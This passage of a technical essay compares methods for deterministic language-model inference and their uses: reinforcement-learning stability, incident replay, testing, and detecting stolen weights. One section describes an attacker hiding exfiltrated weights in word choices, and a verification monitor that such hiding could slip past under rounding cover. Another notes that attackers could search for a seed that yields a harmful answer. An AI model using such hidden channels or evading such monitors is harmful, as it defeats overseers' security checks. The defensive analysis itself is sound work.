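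Gond and colleagues propose LLM-42, a method that allows rounding errors on the server and then corrects those that change the output. Suppose the model has computed its first token under fixed conditions.

1. The server generates three more tokens at full speed, in whatever batches happen to form.
2. It then runs all four tokens through the model again in one pass of fixed shape, so the order of addition is always the same.
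3. If the second pass agrees with all three new tokens, the server releases them, along with a fourth that the second pass has produced.
4. If the two passes disagree at, say, the second new token, the server keeps the first, takes the second from the checking pass, and discards the third.
5. In either case, it overwrites the cache with numbers from the checking pass, so that no trace of the earlier batches remains.

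The check takes little time because a GPU can process many known tokens together far faster than it can generate them one by one. In practice the windows are longer, usually 32 to 64 tokens. In one test, more than half of the requests never needed a correction. The operator can also apply the check only to requests that need it. In the test with eleven requests, the server ran at 911 tokens per second when one of them was checked.

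MarginGate, from Chu and colleagues, narrows the check further, to steps where the logit gap is below a threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold of 0.5 sent 4% of steps for checking and made 97.5% of answers match the reference exactly. Getting the remaining 2.5% to match required a threshold of 4.0 and checks on 19% of steps. On the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where some flips involved tokens from far down the ranking, half of all steps needed a check, and MarginGate was slower than checking everything. MarginGate also misses any flip at a gap wider than the threshold, so its reliability depends on the tests used to choose that threshold.

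### Different GPUs, and different training

Most of these methods give repeatable results only if every run uses the same type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on three types of Nvidia GPU and found that 31% to 100% of answers differed between at least two of them, depending on the model and the test. LayerCast reduced that to 0.51% or less. Cooper and colleagues' method, ReproFuse, computes the large matrix multiplications in FP32, using instructions whose results a published standard defines to the last bit, and fixes the order of addition for each matrix size. Across the twelve combinations of model and test, only one answer still differed, because of an attention kernel that ReproFuse does not replace.

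The same experiments revealed a cause of variation unrelated to arithmetic. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 includes the date. When a test ran past midnight, up to 38% of answers differed between GPUs for that reason alone. Cooper and colleagues set a fixed date before taking their measurements.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead. They fine-tuned it with an added penalty for small gaps:

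loss = usual loss + max(0, *m* − *g*)

Here *g* is the logit gap and *m* is the target gap, which is at most twice the size of a near-worst-case perturbation. The penalty disappears once *g* reaches *m*.

| Target gap *m* | Flips in about 30,000 steps | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 197 | 35.9% |
| 0.375 | 177 | 34.7% |
| 0.75 | 139 | 33.5% |
| 1.5 | 128 | 33.1% |

The largest target cut flips by 35% but lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The smallest lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, which could be chance, but cut flips by only 10%. The remaining flips occurred at gaps of about the same size as before, because training does not change the hardware's rounding error. The benefit also did not carry over from maths to programming. All the trained models had about half a billion parameters or fewer, so the penalty's effect on a large model is unclear.

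The table below summarises the methods. The overheads of LayerCast, LLM-42 and MarginGate come from one comparison by Chu and colleagues on a single GPU. The other figures come from different hardware and tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Measured cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | 1.6 to 10.3 times the usual time per token | Every request, on one fixed setup |
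| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times | Every request, on one fixed setup tuned for its traffic |
| Full FP32 | About twice the memory and computation | Makes flips very rare |
| LayerCast | 2.3 to 4.7 times the usual time | Makes flips very rare, including across GPU types |
| LLM-42 | 1.5 to 1.7 times when it checks every token | Only the requests that need it |
| MarginGate | 1.1 to 1.8 times | Greedy decoding, with a threshold for each model |
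| ReproFuse | 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast | Three Nvidia GPU types, but not attention |
| Training for wider gaps | 2.9 points of accuracy | 35% fewer flips, on one task |

### Who uses it, and why reinforcement learning matters

In January 2026, Gond and colleagues wrote that deterministic inference was largely confined to debugging and verification. At least one leading laboratory, the Chinese company DeepSeek, has since gone further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels that the company built to make every stage, from initial training to answering users, agree bit for bit.

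DeepSeek had to solve a scheduling problem to make this fast. Its main attention kernel gives each request to a single processing unit, which fixes the order of addition. Suppose a GPU has 100 units and 110 requests. After the first 100 requests, 90 units sit idle while the other ten process the rest. DeepSeek therefore wrote a second kernel that spreads one request over several units but adds the numbers in the same order as the first. The company calls the remaining overhead negligible but gives no figure. This is one company's account of its own system, and it does not show how common the practice is elsewhere.

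The strongest commercial reason to adopt such kernels is reinforcement learning. Laboratories often generate answers with one engine and calculate the training updates with another. The updates depend on the probability the model assigned to each token when generating it. If the second engine calculates slightly different probabilities, the model is in effect trained on the answers of a slightly different model.

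Xin and colleagues measured the mismatch. With a standard setup for Llama-3.1-8B, the two engines agreed to the last bit on between 1% and 48% of tokens, depending on the training step. When both used Detent's kernels and constants, they agreed on every token, and generation took 3% longer per token.

In a second experiment, Xin and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using a recipe that others had found to be unstable in BF16. With standard kernels, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the model's success rate on a maths competition fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With matching kernels, the reward rose to 0.843 and training was still stable at step 600, but the whole process took 1.18 times as long per token. The experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary training would collapse, because the recipe was chosen for its tendency to do so.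 Switching from BF16 to FP16 also narrows the mismatch. Even so, a laboratory that spends heavily on reinforcement learning has a good reason to accept slower training in return for protection against a failed run. Once it has the kernels, using them to answer users takes little extra engineering.

### Replays, tests and stolen weights

Determinism is also useful for safety, for example in replaying an incident. If an agent deletes a database, investigators will want to rerun it from the same point, then change one thing at a time, such as a sentence in its instructions, to see what affects the outcome. With ordinary kernels, a rerun may turn out differently because the server was busier the first time.

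Batch-invariant kernels are not strictly necessary for this. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that ordinary kernels gave bitwise identical results when repeated with the same inputs, GPU type, software, number format and division of the model between GPUs. An operator could therefore record the batches along with the request and recreate them. But the record would have to cover every pass that contributed to the answer, because the cache carries rounding errors forward. With batch-invariant kernels, the operator needs only the request and, for an agent, whatever its tools returned.

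The operator must also keep the old setup, because Xin and colleagues' outputs match only while the model, the deployment and Detent's constants stay the same. A deterministic kernel can't reproduce an output if the model is no longer available, as METR found when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

Deterministic inference can also make tests match deployment. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school maths problems to an ordinary SGLang server at three levels of load.

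| Model | Problems where the text changed | Problems where the final answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 | 16 |

A developer who tests a model on a quiet server is therefore testing something slightly different from what users get on a busy one. On a deterministic server, load doesn't affect the output, so a prompt that passes a greedy test will also pass in deployment. This guarantee covers only the exact prompts tested and no longer applies if a user adds even one word.

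The third use is detecting the theft of a model's weights. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who has taken control of a server that runs a model and wants to send the weights out of the data centre. Security staff would notice a huge file, but the server already sends out a great deal of text, and the attacker could hide data in the choice of words while keeping the answers normal to read.

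The defence is to check whether the model would have produced the same tokens. If the server has to use a known seed for its random draws, a separate, trusted machine can repeat the calculation for a sample of answers and see which token should have come next at each point. Hiding a message requires changing some of those tokens, and the changes stand out as mismatches.

Rounding error complicates the check, because an honest server will also sometimes pick a different token. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely an honest server is to pick each token, and flag tokens that are too unlikely. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this would slow the theft at least 200-fold, with false alarms in at most 1% of cases. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a system that sends out one terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The check does not cover a model that outputs its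 own weights as part of its normal behaviour.

So the method tolerates some nondeterminism and does not need batch-invariant kernels. Those kernels should still make it stronger, because an attacker could hide something in any token that rounding could explain.

### The case against determinism

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case against deterministic inference in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They argue that a language model represents a range of possible answers, and that reducing this range to one answer per prompt hides what the model is like. They report four kinds of evidence.

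1. A single deterministic run misjudges how well a model follows instructions. Models that looked perfectly reliable on a standard prompt often failed when the researchers reworded or reordered it.
2. Some abilities appear suddenly as models get larger when researchers sample many answers, but do not show up under greedy decoding.
3. Methods that have a model try several lines of reasoning and compare the results work much worse when every attempt is the same.
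4. Deterministic tests underestimate danger, because some harmful answers appear only over many samples. Determinism also makes an attack that works once work every time.

The first three points are reasonable objections to greedy decoding and to judging a model by one answer. Some independent evidence supports them. For example, DeepSWE-preview's success rate dropped at temperature zero, although Devstral-2's did not. The first point is partly about changing the prompt, which a tester can do just as easily on a deterministic server.

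None of this counts against deterministic arithmetic. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from accidental variation in the hardware. Their evidence concerns the loss of deliberate sampling, while batch-invariant kernels remove only the accidental variation. An engine with such kernels can still sample. The example in vLLM's documentation uses a temperature of 0.7, and SGLang supports sampling in its deterministic mode. With either engine, a researcher can sample a thousand different answers and then reproduce them exactly.

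On the fourth point, greedy tests certainly miss some harmful answers that sampling would produce, but Broadwater's tests showed that they do not always underestimate the overall rate of harmful answers. In either case, the remedy is to test a model the way users will run it, with many samples if they will use sampling.

Full determinism would guarantee that a successful attack works again, but accidental variation does little to prevent that now. By the earlier estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, determinism would raise the chance that a second copy fails after the first only from about 94% to 100%.

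Joshi and colleagues would keep determinism for debugging, regression tests and some audits, where they call it extremely valuable. For general use, they would prefer engineers to aim for the same spread of answers from one day to the next, and for the same meaning even when the words differ. Deterministic arithmetic makes the first goal easier to reach because it removes a source of drift that nobody controls.

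### Is lost decorrelation a cost?

In principle, deterministic inference makes copies more likely to fail together, because greedy copies with deterministic arithmetic have a ρ of exactly 1. The size of the increase depends on how far below 1 ρ was before.

Xin and colleagues' maths results allow another estimate of ρ, with the advantage of larger models and three realistic loads. Qwen3-30B-A3B's final answer changed across the three runs on 33 of 1,319 problems. On each of those problems, at most two of the three pairs of runs can disagree about whether the answer is right, so two runs disagree on at most 22 problems on average, or 1.7%. The model was right about 94% of the time, and independent runs with that accuracy would disagree on about 11.5% of problems. ρ is therefore at least 0.85. The same calculation gives at least 0.92 for Llama-3.1-70B.

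These figures are for correctness, not harm, but they are close to the estimates from refusals. At such values, a thousand copies count as 1.1 or 1.2 independent copies, and determinism would reduce that to one.

The loss could be larger for agents on long tasks, since the rough estimates of ρ for Devstral-2 were only 0.4 to 0.5. But batch-invariant kernels would not remove the variation that came from tools and timing.

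Losing decorrelation between copies is therefore a drawback of deterministic inference, but a minor one for most uses. It would matter more in a system where many greedy agents receive the same long task at once and joint failure would be disastrous. Even there, accidental variation is unreliable protection, because an engineer who upgrades the kernels for speed may remove it without knowing that anyone relied on it.

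### Recorded seeds

An operator who wants copies to differ can combine deterministic arithmetic with sampling, give each copy its own random seed, and record the seed.

A seed is a number from which software calculates a series of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same series. SGLang uses the seed to calculate noise for every candidate token, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. With Gumbel noise, each token's chance of being picked equals its softmax probability.

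The refund example shows how this works at temperature 1. The noise values are invented.

| | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.5 | 1.35 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Noise from seed A | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Total for copy A | **2.7** | 1.75 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Noise from seed B | −0.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total for copy B | 2.0 | **2.95** | 1.1 | −0.7 |

Copy A looks up the order and copy B escalates the case. If something goes wrong with copy B, an investigator can rerun it with seed B and watch it escalate the case again.

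The seed is not enough without deterministic arithmetic, because two totals can be nearly tied, just as two logits can, and a rounding error can then change which is larger. With both in place, Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers at temperature 1 from each of three models and reproduced all of them bit for bit in different batches. When they tested SGLang's own deterministic mode, its seeded answers changed whenever another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule.

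Recorded seeds also let investigators replay the incident exactly and then run the same situation again with a hundred new seeds to see how often the harm recurs. A purely greedy system does not allow both. These reruns are needed to estimate ρ for harmful actions, and the operator can repeat them later to check whether a fix has worked.

Seeds take up little storage, since a billion of them at eight bytes each fit in eight gigabytes, but the kernels slow generation. In the same tests, Detent generated sampled answers at 84% to 92% of the usual speed. Where the leading commercial models no longer have a temperature setting, users can't set this up themselves, so the provider would have to do it.

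Sampling also reduces safety. Labels flipped on more of Larsen's harmful requests at temperature 1 than at temperature zero, so someone who can keep retrying has more borderline requests to exploit. The operator gains little independence between copies in return. By the earlier estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, a thousand copies count as 1.6 independent ones with sampling, instead of 1.1.

Two mistakes would undo even that. One is giving every copy the same seed, which makes them match completely. This is easy to do by accident because, as Gond and colleagues point out, many developers set the seed to 42 out of habit. The other is letting users choose the seed, because an attacker could try seeds until one produced a harmful answer and then use that seed on every copy. The server should pick the seeds unpredictably and show them only to people who need to replay a run.
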